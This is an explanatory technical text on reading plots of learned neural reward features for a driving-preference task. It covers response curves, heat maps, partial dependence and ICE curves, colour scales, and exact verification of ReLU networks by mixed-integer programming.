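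The differences in the table are per state, and they add up over a clip. At a learned weight of 0.30, ten states at 60° instead of 90° add about 0.7 to the total. If two clips were otherwise identical, this would turn an even choice into a 67% preference. In practice the clips would differ in other ways, because a car driving at 60° soon leaves its lane.

For speed, the sum is

reward(v) = −w_speed × (v − 1)² + w_learned × φ_nn(v) + constant

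If the speed weight is 0.5 and the learned weight is 0.3, the hand-coded term makes speed −0.5 worse than speed 1 by 0.5 × 2.25 = 1.125. The learned feature can differ by at most 2 between any two states, which changes the reward by at most 0.6, so it could never make reversing the better choice. Between speeds 0.8 and 1, the hand-coded term differs by only 0.02. A learned feature that is 0.1 higher at 0.8 adds 0.03, which is enough to make the slower speed better. A slight slope near top speed can therefore change how fast the car goes more than the dip for reversing does, even though the dip may be the most visible part of a speed curve.

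Adding the features also guards against a subtler mistake. The network learns alongside the hand-coded features, so it learns whatever they leave unexplained, and this can look like the opposite of what the driver wants. Say that 0.4 × sin θ would describe a driver's taste best, but the heading weight is 0.6. A learned feature of −0.5 × sin θ with a weight of 0.4 would correct this exactly:

0.6 × sin θ − 0.4 × 0.5 × sin θ = 0.4 × sin θ

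The learned curve has a valley at 90° and a peak at 270°, which by itself would suggest that the driver prefers facing backward, but the total still peaks at 90°. The learned feature may be correcting the hand-coded features, because their weights started from estimates that didn't include it. Katz and colleagues then updated those weights only once every 20 passes through the training data, while the network changed on every pass.

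### Three checks on the plot

**Do the values at 0° and 360° agree?** They should, as the sine's do, because both angles are the same heading. But the network receives them as different inputs, so its values can differ. If the learned feature were −0.9 at 0° and −0.2 at 360°, with a weight of 0.3, the reward would jump by 0.21 when a car facing right turned by a fraction of a degree, which no driver could have intended.

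*SoK* (2021), a review of how neural networks represent the orientation of vehicles, describes the same break in the angle scale. Using only the sine or only the cosine removes the break but gives some directions the same value, while using the two together solves both problems. *On the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (2018) gives a general definition of representations without such breaks. Both works are mainly about networks that predict an orientation, but the remedy also works for an input. If a driving network received sin θ and cos θ in place of θ, the two ends of its heading curve would always match, and it could still distinguish right from left, but it would need to be trained from scratch.

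Matching ends are weak evidence if both lie close to −1, because the tanh flattens the curve there and can produce a flat stretch on its own. For example, if the value before the tanh is −3 for a car facing sideways and −6 for a car facing backward, the feature is −0.995 and −0.99999 respectively, and the plot shows a flat line.

User 1's curve could be flat because the tanh hides a difference between headings. Before the tanh, the network may compute a lower value for facing backward than for facing sideways, as the sine does. Plotting the value before the tanh as a second curve would test this. If that curve slopes, the tanh causes the plateau. If it is also flat, the network computes nearly the same value for all these headings. It's best to take this value directly from the network, because it can't be recovered from an output that has been rounded to exactly −1.

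The plateau is part of the car's reward, because the reward uses the output after the tanh. But it doesn't show that the driver is indifferent, since it can also persist because training has little effect there. The slope of the tanh is 1 − φ², which is 1 when the feature is 0 but only 0.02 when the feature is −0.99. An answer that would raise or lower the curve there therefore has about a fiftieth of the influence it would have in the middle of the scale.

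**Do all the panels share one vertical scale?** Many plotting programs stretch each curve to fill its panel, so a feature that varies only between 0.70 and 0.74 appears to vary as much as one that ranges from −1 to 1. Katz and colleagues avoided this by drawing both the heading and speed panels from −1 to 1.

Even when drivers' learned features are plotted on the same scale, their effects on the reward also depend on their weights. If one driver's feature varies by 1.6 and has a weight of 0.05, turning the car changes the reward by at most 0.08 per state. If another driver's feature varies by only 0.4 but has a weight of 0.5, the change can reach 0.2, two and a half times as much, although the curve is flatter. A more useful heading plot shows the weighted sum of the learned and hand-coded features, minus its value at 90°. Every curve then passes through zero at 90°, and its height elsewhere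 is the reward per state that the car gains or loses by not driving straight.

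## Reading a heat map of two inputs

A position on the road has two coordinates, so showing where a driver likes to be takes a heat map rather than a single curve. For user 1, Katz and colleagues drew the learned feature as a heat map of the road, with the robot car's speed fixed at 1 and its heading at 90°. A red car marks the human-driven vehicle, and brighter colours mean higher values. The feature is low close to the red car and beyond the edges of the road, and highest just to the left of the red car.

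### Which car moves

The pattern that Katz and colleagues describe couldn't come from keeping the robot car still and moving the other car to each point on the map, though the caption seems to say this when it describes the feature "for various locations of the human-driven vehicle". Moving the other car changes only one of the network's inputs, the distance d, so the map would consist of rings around the robot car, with no brighter side and no drop at the edge of the road.

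Each point must therefore be a place for the robot car, while the red car stays fixed. The caption makes sense if the "various locations" are the places where the researchers put the red car. With the red car at (x_h, y_h), the colour at a point (x, y) is

m(x, y) = f(x, √((x − x_h)² + (y − y_h)²), 90°, 1)

The table gives the inputs x_r and d at four points around the red car. In the second column, the red car stays in the middle lane and the robot car moves. In the third column, the robot car stays in the middle lane and the red car moves.

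| Robot car's place relative to the red car | Robot car moves | Red car moves |
|---|---|---|
| One lane to the left | x_r = −0.17, d = 0.17 | x_r = 0, d = 0.17 |
| One lane to the right | x_r = 0.17, d = 0.17 | x_r = 0, d = 0.17 |
| 0.17 ahead | x_r = 0, d = 0.17 | x_r = 0, d = 0.17 |
| 0.17 behind | x_r = 0, d = 0.17 | x_r = 0, d = 0.17 |

Only the second column allows left and right to differ.

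### What the bright region could mean

Katz and colleagues interpret the bright region as "a preference to maintain speed and keep up with traffic". This is a reasonable guess, since a car that stays beside another one is keeping up with it. But the map can't be used to compare speeds, because the robot car's speed is 1 everywhere on it and the other car's speed isn't an input.

The bright region could also reflect a preference for a lane. If the robot car is in the middle lane and the red car is beside it in the right-hand lane, the inputs are x_r = 0 and d = 0.17. If the red car is in the left-hand lane instead, the inputs are the same, although the robot car is now on the red car's right. The network can represent a sideways position combined with a distance, but not "left of the other car" itself. In the training clips, a robot car in the left-hand lane is always to the left of the other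 car, so the drivers' answers couldn't distinguish the two preferences either.

A third possibility is that the learned feature offsets the hand-coded collision feature, which is harsh on cars in neighbouring lanes. Directly alongside, one lane over, its value is

−exp(−7 × 0.17²) = −0.82

A complete overlap of the two cars scores −1, so the collision feature penalizes driving alongside almost as much as a crash. A driver who is comfortable there would give answers that push the learned feature up in that region. If the collision weight is 0.5, driving alongside lowers the reward by 0.41 per state. A learned feature that is 1 higher there than far away, with a weight of 0.3, adds 0.30. The learned map then peaks beside the red car, but the total reward from these two features is still 0.11 lower there than far away. A map of the total weighted reward would show whether user 1's reward favours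 that spot.

### Symmetry from a missing input

The map looks the same in front of the red car and behind it. Katz and colleagues trace this to the distance input, which is the same at equal gaps ahead and behind. Any network with these four inputs, even an untrained one, would produce this symmetry, so the symmetry provides no information about what user 1 wants.

The rest of the reward doesn't make up for this, because the hand-coded collision feature squares the gap along the road and the other three hand-coded features ignore the red car. With everything else equal, this reward can't favour being ahead of the red car over being behind it, however strongly the driver prefers it.

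Drawing the same map for a few networks with random parameters can catch such symmetries before anyone attributes them to a person. If a symmetry appears in all of these maps, it comes from the inputs.

A missing input can also move the peak. Suppose a driver's true values in the left-hand lane are 0.8 when 0.3 ahead of the red car, 0.5 when level with it and 0 when 0.3 behind. The positions ahead and behind are the same distance from the red car, so the network must give them the same value. If the clips contain both equally often, that value may be around 0.4, the average of 0.8 and 0. The map would then peak level with the red car, although this driver most wants to be ahead. User 1's apparent wish to keep up with traffic could result from this kind of averaging.

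### Adding a fifth input

Katz and colleagues trained a new network for user 1 with one more input:

(y_r − y_h)/(v_r − v_h)

This input is the robot car's lead along the road divided by its speed advantage. When both cars drive straight, the gap between them is growing if the value is positive and shrinking if it is negative. The absolute value is a length of time. For example, if the robot car is 0.2 behind and 0.1 faster, the input is −2, and the cars will be level in two units of time.

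The new map isn't symmetric, because being in front now scores higher than being behind. Values are still low near the red car and off the road, and the area to the left is still favoured. The change makes the compromise explanation of the first map more plausible. The researchers add that the extra input didn't have the same effect for all users, so the result shouldn't be generalised to all drivers.

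Almost any network with this input would produce an asymmetric map, so the asymmetry alone means little. Its direction and size are the evidence, but the direction has two explanations. The robot car drives at its top speed everywhere on the map. If the other car is slower, the robot car's speed advantage is a positive constant, so the new input is the lead along the road multiplied by a fixed number.

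| | Robot car in front | Robot car behind |
|---|---|---|
| Robot car faster | Gap grows, input positive | Gap shrinks, input negative |
| Robot car slower | Gap shrinks, input negative | Gap grows, input positive |

In the first row, being in front and having a growing gap always go together. User 1 may like to lead, or may dislike closing in on another car. A second map with the robot car slower than the other car would help separate these two explanations. If the front is still brighter, the feature rewards being in front. If the area behind becomes brighter, it rewards a growing gap.

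The caption gives the robot car's speed but not the other car's, and computing the new input requires both. With a lead of 0.2, the input is 0.4 if the other car's speed is 0.5, and 2 if that speed is 0.9. Readers can't redraw the map without knowing which speed the researchers used.

The input is also undefined when the two speeds are equal, because the formula then divides by zero, and it can be extreme when they are nearly equal. With a lead of 0.2, a speed advantage of 0.01 gives 20, and a disadvantage of 0.01 gives −20. Such inputs can push the tanh close to −1 or 1, so a tiny change of speed could swing the feature from one end of its range to the other. This is especially awkward for studying whether a driver likes to keep up with traffic, because keeping up means matching the other car's speed. Giving the network y_r − y_h and v_r − v_h as two separate inputs would avoid the problem.

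### What a map shows that two curves miss

A heat map can show an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another. The table below lists invented feature values for three speeds and three distances, with sideways position and heading held fixed. The anchor point is the middle cell.

| | Speed 0.4 | Speed 0.7 | Speed 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance 0.2 | 0.3 (−0.2) | 0.0 | −0.6 (0.1) |
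| Distance 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Distance 0.8 | 0.0 (0.2) | 0.4 | 0.7 (0.5) |

The speed curve through the anchor is the middle row, which rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The distance curve is the middle column, which rises from 0.0 to 0.4. In the top row, close to the other car, the feature falls steeply as speed increases. Neither curve shows this fall, so someone who saw only the curves would conclude that this driver likes to go fast and keep a distance.

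The numbers in brackets are what the corners would be if the two inputs acted separately. Each is the sum of the values where the corner's row and column cross the two curves, minus the anchor value. For the top right corner this gives 0.0 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, but the actual value is −0.6. The difference of −0.7 is the interaction at that corner. Computing the interaction for every cell produces a second heat map, which is zero everywhere if the inputs don't interact.

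This second map is useful because interactions are hard to judge by eye. The function −p² − q² is a sum of two separate effects, but it produces a round bright spot that may look like an interaction between p and q. For user 1's position map, the calculation should use x_r and d as the axes, because a sideways move usually changes both.

The tanh can also create an interaction. Suppose two inputs each add 1 to the value before the tanh, which starts at 0. The first to change raises the output by 0.76 and the second by only 0.20, although neither affects the other inside the network. This interaction is part of the reward, but it comes only from the tanh. The tanh alone can't produce a reversal like the one in the top row, because it always increases.

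### Maps with a known answer

Nobody can check user 1's map against the truth, because there is no formula for what user 1 wants. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, avoided this problem by choosing the features themselves and then teaching them to networks. They worked with a robot arm. One of their six features measures how far the arm's hand intrudes on the space above a laptop:

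max(0.3 − horizontal distance from the laptop in metres, 0)

The network learns the feature without access to this formula, from movements that Bobu and colleagues call feature traces. In each trace, a person moves the arm from a state where the feature is high to one where it is low, and the network learns from the order of the states along the way.

The researchers drew the maps from 10,000 states sampled uniformly from those the arm can reach. They computed the true and learned feature values for each state, projected the states onto a plane and averaged the values in each grid cell. For the laptop feature, the plane shows the hand's horizontal position. The researchers describe the white pixels in the maps as an artefact of sampling.

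Each cell in these maps averages over different hand heights and arm postures, which a slice would hold fixed. This averaging can hide errors. If a learned laptop feature were 0.2 too high when the hand is low and 0.2 too low when the hand is high, the two errors could cancel and the map would look perfect.

The error measure avoids this weakness because it compares the features state by state. Bobu and colleagues averaged the squared difference between the learned and true values over the 10,000 states. In the example above, this average is 0.04 even though the map shows no error. They then divided it by the average error of untrained networks, so a score of 1 means the learned feature is no better than a random one. For each number of traces, they trained ten times with different selections of traces.

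With ten traces, most of the learned maps closely resembled the true ones. The exception was a feature that penalises the hand for being above either of two objects and, less strongly, for passing between them. The network learned its general shape but not the details. Its 27 inputs were the coordinates of all the arm's joints and the objects, many of which are correlated. The details improved when the researchers kept only the nine coordinates of the hand and the two objects, so too many inputs can make a map less accurate, just as too few can.

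Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people teach three features to a simulated arm and then showed them pictures of the results. Seeing the pictures seemed to strengthen the participants' belief that they had taught the robot well. The error measure supports that belief, since their features were much closer in quality to the experts' than to random ones. For the driving feature, there are only pictures. The closest substitute for an error measure would be to have a program answer the driving queries according to a known feature, train the same kind of network on those answers, and check how much of the known map the network recovers.

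### Colour scale, clipping and normalisation

Readers first need to know which end of the colour scale is high. In Bobu and colleagues' feature maps, blue is low and yellow is high, but in their pictures of demonstrated movements, yellow marks low reward and blue marks high reward. A high feature value also doesn't always mean a good one. Their table feature is highest when the hand is farthest from the table, but the person teaching it wants the hand close, so someone used to the driving maps would read this map backwards.

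Crameri, Shephard and Heron (2020) warn in *The misuse of colour in science communication* that rainbow colour scales create false boundaries in some places and hide small variations in others. They report that the resulting visual error can exceed 7% of the displayed range. On a scale from −1 to 1, that is 0.14, enough to make a moderate preference appear or disappear. Yellow is the brightest colour in a rainbow scale but lies between green and red. If red marks the high end, a peak appears as a darker red centre inside a bright yellow ring, and a reader who assumes that brighter means higher would mistake the ring for the peak.

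*Good Colour Maps* (2015) likewise advises against rainbow scales in general, because their lightness rises and falls. *Science in a Blink* (2024), however, cites recent studies in which rainbow-like scales helped people interpret maps of this kind. Even so, when the legend is "brighter means higher", lightness has to increase steadily from one end of the scale to the other.

Crameri and colleagues recommend a diverging scale, which has a different colour on each side of a central value, for data with a natural centre such as zero. On a map of a learned feature, such a scale would draw a border between apparently good and bad places. The border would be meaningless, because the drivers' choices don't determine the feature's overall level. Diverging scales do suit maps of differences from a chosen state and the interaction map described above, where zero means no interaction.

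The best colour scale also depends on which values are common. *Beyond the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Duan et al., 2026) ranked colour scales by how well people can tell their colours apart, first on their own and then when applied to particular data. The rankings changed substantially when most of the data fell in a narrow range. A feature that ends in a tanh may have most of its values near −1 or 1, in which case the colours at the two ends of the scale would matter most.

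Plotting programs can clip a heat map by giving every value beyond a chosen limit the same colour, which leaves more colours for the remaining values. If the upper limit is 0.5, then 0.55 and 0.95 look identical. The bright region beside the red car would become a single colour, and a reader might conclude that the driver doesn't care where in that region the car is. A separate colour for clipped cells prevents this mistake, and the caption can give the highest value and its position.

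**Normalisation.** Stretching the colours to fit each map's own range exaggerates small differences, just as stretching the vertical axis does for a curve. If the five-input map ran only from 0.55 to 0.65, values of 0.62 in front of the red car and 0.58 behind it would look like a strong preference. On a fixed scale from −1 to 1, the difference would be almost invisible. The captions of user 1's two maps give no numbers for the colours, so readers can't tell from them how strong the preference for being in front is.

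Rescaling can distort numerical comparisons too. Before comparing whole rewards, Bobu and colleagues rescaled each one to run from 0 to 1 over the test states. This makes rewards with different units comparable, but extreme values can distort the result. If one state has a reward of 10 and all the others lie between 0 and 1, rescaling puts the others in the bottom tenth of the range. Differences among them become 10 times smaller, and squared differences 100 times smaller, so a reward could rank these states badly and still get a low error.

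## Covering more of the input space than one slice

A response curve such as user 1's heading curve holds only at its anchor point. Sometimes we can show that the anchor doesn't matter. When it does, we can draw many curves, compute the feature's exact limits over a whole region, or learn a reward that people can read without slices.

### When one curve per input is enough

A function is additive if it is a sum of separate functions of one input each:

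f(x₁, …, xₙ) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Suppose we draw the curve for x₁ at an anchor a and again at an anchor b. At any value of x₁, the first curve minus the second is

[f₂(a₂) + … + fₙ(aₙ)] − [f₂(b₂) + … + fₙ(bₙ)]

This doesn't contain x₁, so the gap between the curves is the same everywhere along the axis. The curves have the same shape, and one is simply higher than the other. One curve per input then describes the whole function. For the driving feature's four inputs, the value at any state would be

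f(x) = (sum of the 4 single values) − 3 × (value at the anchor)

where each single value comes from one of the four curves. If the anchor value is 0.3 and the curves give 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 for some recorded state, the formula predicts 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5. As with the similar formula for pairs of inputs, we can compare such predictions with the network's output at a few dozen recorded states.

It's better to run this test on the value before the tanh, because the tanh can create interactions. If that value is additive, the final curves still rise and fall in the same places at every anchor. The value is certain to be additive if each hidden unit responds to only one input, but training doesn't encourage this.

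### Many anchors in one plot

*Sliceplorer* (Torsney-Weir, Sedlmair and Möller, 2017) presents a program that draws the curves for many anchors on top of each other, with one panel per input. The driving feature would need four panels, however many anchors there are. If the curves in a panel are all parallel, that input acts separately from the others, but if they cross or have different shapes, it interacts with them.

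The anchors come from a Sobol sequence, a list of points that fills a space evenly. Along one axis, the sequence visits the midpoint, then the middle of each half, then the middle of each quarter, and so on. Sobol points avoid most of the gaps and clumps that random points leave, and the user can add more points without moving the old ones. For the driving feature, 200 anchors with 50 values per curve need 200 × 50 × 4 = 40,000 evaluations, which take very little compute for such a small network.

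Two hundred overlaid curves can be hard to read, so Sliceplorer also groups similar curves and gives each group its own colour. Torsney-Weir and colleagues show 500 curves for one input of a five-input test function. In the plain plot, readers can't tell whether the curves are bowl-shaped or a mix of rising and falling ones. The coloured plot shows one group of rising curves, one of falling curves and one of very low curves. Users can also point at a curve to highlight the curves through the same anchor in the other panels.

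Torsney-Weir and colleagues compared their program with HyperSlice, the matrix of heat maps through one anchor, and with three topological methods. Topological methods find a function's peaks, valleys and saddle points and draw how they connect. The test functions included a neural network with 26 hidden units that predicts house prices. The researchers rated each technique on nine tasks, from 0 (no support for the task) to 3 (direct support). Four visualisation experts then did the same, and the researchers averaged the experts' ratings. In the table, the researchers' rating comes first and the experts' average second. The last column gives the best rating any topological method received.

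| Task | Sliceplorer | HyperSlice | Best topological method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the value at a given input | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 0 |
| Find inputs that give a certain value | 3 / 2 | 2 / 1 | 3 / 1 |
| Judge summaries such as the average | 2 / 2 | 0 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
| Find peaks and valleys | 3 / 2 | 0 / 1 | 3 / 2 |
| Find the range of outputs | 3 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 3 / 1 |
| See what shapes the function has | 3 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 2 |
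| Find unusual regions | 3 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Group regions that behave alike | 3 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| See how inputs act alone and in pairs | 1 / 1 | 3 / 2 | 0 / 0 |

The companion website, *Sliceplorer evaluation results*, lists the researchers' score for Sliceplorer on summaries as 3, while the paper lists it as 2. This difference does not change the overall findings.

The researchers were rating their own program, so the experts' ratings are more useful. Both groups favoured Sliceplorer, but the experts did so by less. Out of a possible 27 points, the researchers gave Sliceplorer 24 and HyperSlice 11, while the experts gave them 17 and 12. There were only four experts, and they often said they didn't know enough about the topological methods to interpret the results, which may have lowered those methods' scores.

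The last row matters most for a learned reward feature. Only HyperSlice shows two-input interactions well. Crossing curves in a Sliceplorer panel show that the input interacts with others, but not which ones. It therefore makes sense to look for crossing curves first and then draw heat maps of the inputs involved.

### Curves through recorded states, and their average

Sobol points cover the whole box of possible inputs evenly, including places where no car in the study ever was. To see how the feature behaves in actual driving, we can use recorded states as anchors instead. Statisticians call the resulting response curves individual conditional expectation curves, or ICE curves. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced them. For the i-th recorded state, the speed curve is

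ICEᵢ(v) = f(xᵢ, dᵢ, θᵢ, v)

where xᵢ, dᵢ and θᵢ are the robot car's recorded position, distance and heading. Each driver's 70 training answers involve 140 clips. Taking one state from each clip gives 140 curves and avoids filling the plot with near-copies from consecutive moments.

Partial dependence, which the statistician Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001, is the average of these curves:

PD(v) = (ICE₁(v) + … + ICE_N(v)) / N

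If the function is additive, the average has the same shape as every single curve and nothing is lost. Otherwise it can hide almost everything. Here is an example that the driving network could easily produce. Let p = −x_r/0.17, which is 1 in the left-hand lane, 0 in the middle lane and −1 in the right-hand lane, and let q = v_r − 0.7. Suppose the value before the tanh is

z = ½ (|p + q| − |p − q|)

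Since |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t), this takes only four of the network's 100 hidden units. The feature, tanh(z), has these values:

| Robot car's lane | Speed 0.4 | Speed 0.7 | Speed 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 0.29 | 0 | −0.29 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The feature rises with speed in the left-hand lane and falls with speed in the right-hand lane, and the two curves cross at 0.7. If the recorded states include both lanes equally often, the partial dependence is flat, and a reader would conclude that this driver doesn't care about speed. The single curve for the middle lane, where Katz and colleagues put the car for their speed plots, is also flat.

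The effect on predicted choices can be large. If the feature has a weight of 0.5, going from speed 0.4 to 1.0 in the left-hand lane adds 0.29 to the reward per state, or 2.9 over ten states. If two clips differed only in this way, the model would give the faster one a 95% chance of being preferred in the left-hand lane, but only 5% in the right-hand lane.

The average also depends on where the car drove. If 60% of the recorded states are in the left-hand lane and 40% in the right-hand lane, the partial dependence rises from −0.06 to 0.06. This slight upward slope describes neither lane, and a different set of clips could reverse it.

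Goldstein and colleagues demonstrate the same problem by fitting a model to 1,000 simulated cases. In the simulation, the outcome falls by 5 for each unit increase in one input when a second input is negative, and rises by 5 when the second input is positive. The model's partial dependence on the first input suggested no meaningful relationship, but its ICE curves clearly formed a rising set and a falling set.

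They also give three ways to make a crowded plot easier to read. The first is to subtract from each curve its value at a chosen point, such as the lowest speed, so that all the curves start at zero and only their changes remain. In a model of Boston house prices, the partial dependence on the age of the homes was nearly flat. But the shifted curves spread apart as age increased, some rising and others falling, and the differences reached about 14% of the range of prices.

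Another option is to colour the curves by a second input. In the Boston model, predicted prices rose with age in areas where homes had more rooms than the median, and fell with age in the other areas. For the driving example, colouring the speed curves by lane would reveal the pattern.

The last method is to plot slopes instead of values. Without interactions, all the slope curves coincide, so any spread between them shows where the input interacts with another. For the driving network, the slope with respect to speed before the tanh is easy to compute exactly. It is the sum, over the hidden units that are on at that state, of each unit's speed coefficient times its last-layer coefficient.

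### Letting a program find the groups

Colouring works well if we already suspect which input matters. Britton (2019), in *VINE*, automates the search. For each input, the program draws the ICE curves and then does three things:

1. It groups curves with similar slopes.
2. For each group, it looks for the single yes-or-no rule about the inputs that best separates the group's cases from all the others, such as "x_r is at most −0.085".
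3. It merges groups with nearly the same rule, meaning the same input, the same direction and thresholds within 5% of that input's range.

The final plot shows each group's average curve and rule beside the overall partial dependence curve. Britton compares the groups to exceptions, since the overall curve applies unless a case meets one of the rules.

Comparing slopes matters here because Britton found that comparing the heights of curves, as Sliceplorer does, produced groups that a person would clearly reject. In the driving example, the rising and falling speed curves have a root-mean-square distance of about 0.34. A second rising curve that lies 0.5 above the first is farther from it than the falling curve is, so a program that compares heights would group the first rising curve with the falling one before grouping the two rising curves.

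Britton tested the plots by using them to predict the model's output. For each case, Britton took one value from each input's plot, using the group whose rule the case meets, and added these values to the average prediction. The closer the total is to the model's real output, the more the plots reveal about the model. VINE's plots predicted the output better than partial dependence plots on several datasets.

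A single rule can't describe every group, however. In the driving example, VINE could label the rising curves "x_r at most −0.085" and the falling ones "x_r above 0.085". The flat curves belong to the middle lane, which lies between those two values, so no single threshold separates them from the rest. A preference for speed only in the left-hand lane and only when the other car is far away would also need a two-part rule. The individual curves behind each group are therefore worth checking, and VINE displays them when the user clicks on the group.

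### Exact limits over a region

However many curves we draw, the feature might do something unexpected between them. Suppose it has a spike that spans a tenth of each input's range. A curve crosses the spike only if all three inputs it holds fixed fall inside it. With 200 random anchors and four curves through each, the chance that at least one curve crosses the spike is about 52%.

For a network like this one, we can compute the highest value over a whole box of inputs exactly. A box allows each input any value within its own range, for example all positions on the road, all distances from 0.2 to 1, all headings from 180° to 360° and all speeds from 0 to 1. The tanh always increases, so it's enough to maximise the value before it:

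z = b + a₁y₁ + … + a₁₀₀y₁₀₀

Each y is the output of one hidden unit, y = ReLU(s), and s is the unit's weighted sum of the inputs plus its constant. The ReLU is the only part that isn't linear. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, replace it with four linear inequalities and a switch δ that is either 0 or 1. If s is always between L and H within the box, these are

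y ≥ 0, y ≥ s, y ≤ Hδ, y ≤ s − L(1 − δ)

When δ is 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ s. Since y ≥ s too, y equals s, and s can't be negative because y isn't. When δ is 0, the third inequality becomes y ≤ 0, so y must be 0, and s can't be positive because y ≥ s. These are the two cases of a ReLU. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that the two descriptions are equivalent, and that treating every ReLU this way gives an exact description of the whole network as long as all the values of L and H are valid.

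The result is a mixed-integer linear program, a problem with a linear goal, linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. For the driving feature it has at most 100 such variables, one per hidden unit, and often fewer, because a unit that is always on or always off within the box doesn't need one. Suppose a unit computes s = 4x_r + 2v_r − 1, and the box allows positions from −0.17 to 0.17 and speeds from 0.7 to 1. The lowest possible s is −0.68 + 1.4 − 1 = −0.28 and the highest is 0.68 + 2 − 1 = 1.68, so the unit can be on or off and needs a whole-number variable. If we restrict the box to positions from 0 to 0.17, the lowest s is 0.4, so the unit is always on and y = s.

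Each of the 100 hidden units changes from off to on across a flat boundary, and 100 such boundaries cut a four-dimensional space into at most 4,087,976 pieces, so most of the about 10³⁰ on-off combinations can't occur. The value before the tanh is linear on each piece, so its maximum over the box is at a corner, where four boundaries or sides of the box meet. With 100 boundaries and eight sides, there are 5,359,095 ways to choose four. A program could compute each intersection, discard those outside the box, and evaluate the network at the rest without a special solver.

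In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) does this for networks with three inputs and 32 ReLUs, which have 8,436 such combinations. Soltanalian also proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no method can be both exact and fast for every ReLU network, even if the networks have only one hidden layer and their parameters are changed slightly at random. The proof concerns deliberately difficult networks whose size can grow without limit, so it doesn't imply that a network with four inputs is hard. Soltanalian also used mixed-integer programming to compute the exact maximum of each of 18 networks with 72 to 188 ReLUs, and the results matched the known answers to within 10⁻¹⁴.

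The method can check whether this feature ever gives a car facing backward a higher value than one facing straight ahead at the same position, distance and speed. User 1's heading curve answers this for only one combination of those three inputs. To check all combinations in a box, we put two copies of the network into one program, set the heading to 270° in the first and 90° in the second, and let them share the other three inputs. We then maximise the first copy's value minus the second's. If the maximum is negative, facing backward never has the higher value in the box. If it's positive, the solver returns a state where facing backward does have the higher value, which makes a good anchor for the next set of curves.

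The highest value may occur at a combination of inputs that is impossible on the road. Extra linear constraints can rule out some of these combinations. For example, the other car is never to the left of the middle lane's centre, so d is always at least −x_r.

These answers cover only the learned feature. The hand-coded features contain sines, squares and exponentials, so the total reward can't be written as a mixed-integer linear program. For some functions of this kind, newer tools can compute guaranteed, though not necessarily exact, bounds and then tighten them by splitting the box into smaller ones.

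### What verification tools can handle now

Most research on this subject checks whether a small change to a picture can change an image classifier's predicted label. Tjeng and colleagues call a verifier complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. Their verifier could handle networks with over 100,000 ReLUs, mainly because most of the units were always on or always off under such small changes. A box that covers the whole road is much larger in relative terms, so fewer units would stay fixed, but the driving network has only 100 units.

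Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 current tools. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which computes fast limits on a graphics card, splits the problem where they are too loose, and uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. It can also process tanh and trigonometric functions. Two of the competition's test sets are close in size to the driving feature:

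| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Time limit per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving feature | 4 | 100 | – |
| Filter for chatbot questions (safeNLP) | 30 | 128 | 20 seconds |
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 300 | 116 seconds |

When researchers first posed the aircraft questions, some took days to answer and others never finished. These tools can easily handle the driving feature.

Competition tools answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the feature ever exceeds 0.5 in a given box. The feature lies between −1 and 1, so we can locate its maximum to within 0.001 by asking eleven questions, each of which halves the interval that contains it. The 2026 competition introduced a format that allows several copies of a network in one question, which is needed to compare two headings.

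The tools can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues counted answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, and found one from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 955 from Agate, an early prototype. If a tool reports a state where the feature exceeds 0.5, we can check it by running the network once on that state. A report that no such state exists is harder to check, so it's worth running a second tool.

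AI models can now do some of this work directly from a network's parameters. In one test in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026), the AI model Astra had to find the largest output of networks with 12 inputs and at least six hidden layers of 64 units. The builders had hidden the maximum on a narrow spike that random inputs miss. Astra found the maximum in all 20 cases and proved it was correct. It merged duplicate units and removed units that could never switch on, until only a small linear problem remained. A trained network probably wouldn't shrink this much, because nothing about training makes exact duplicates likely.

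### Rewards built to be read

This effort is necessary because the feature is a neural network. Another approach is to learn a reward that people can read in full, such as an additive reward, which can be shown completely with one curve per input. If we also allow a separate term for each pair of inputs, the driving feature would need four curves and six heat maps. One of those maps could show the four-unit example above, but the curves and maps could not represent a preference that depends on three inputs at once.

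*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) represents the reward function as a decision tree. Each branching point compares one input with a threshold, and each end point, or leaf, has a fixed reward. For example, one leaf of a driving tree might give a reward of 0.2 when x_r is below −0.085 and speed is at least 0.7. A trajectory's reward is the number of time steps it spends in each leaf times that leaf's reward, added up over the leaves. Interactions between inputs are easy to see because each leaf lists all its conditions.

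The tree comes from the same kind of data as the driving feature. Bewley and Lecue first estimate a score for each trajectory from the choices. They then give each leaf the average score per time step of the trajectories that pass through it, weighted by the time each trajectory spends there. The program repeatedly makes the split that most improves the fit to the scores. Finally, it removes splits, using a penalty on the number of leaves to keep the tree small.

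They tested the method on four simulated control tasks with 600 to 620 choices each, which takes a person about an hour. In one experiment, a program made the choices according to a known reward. Agents trained on the learned trees did as well as agents trained on the known reward in two tasks and slightly worse in the other two. When 62 people made the choices instead, the results in two tasks were slightly worse than with the program's choices, and the method failed in the other two.

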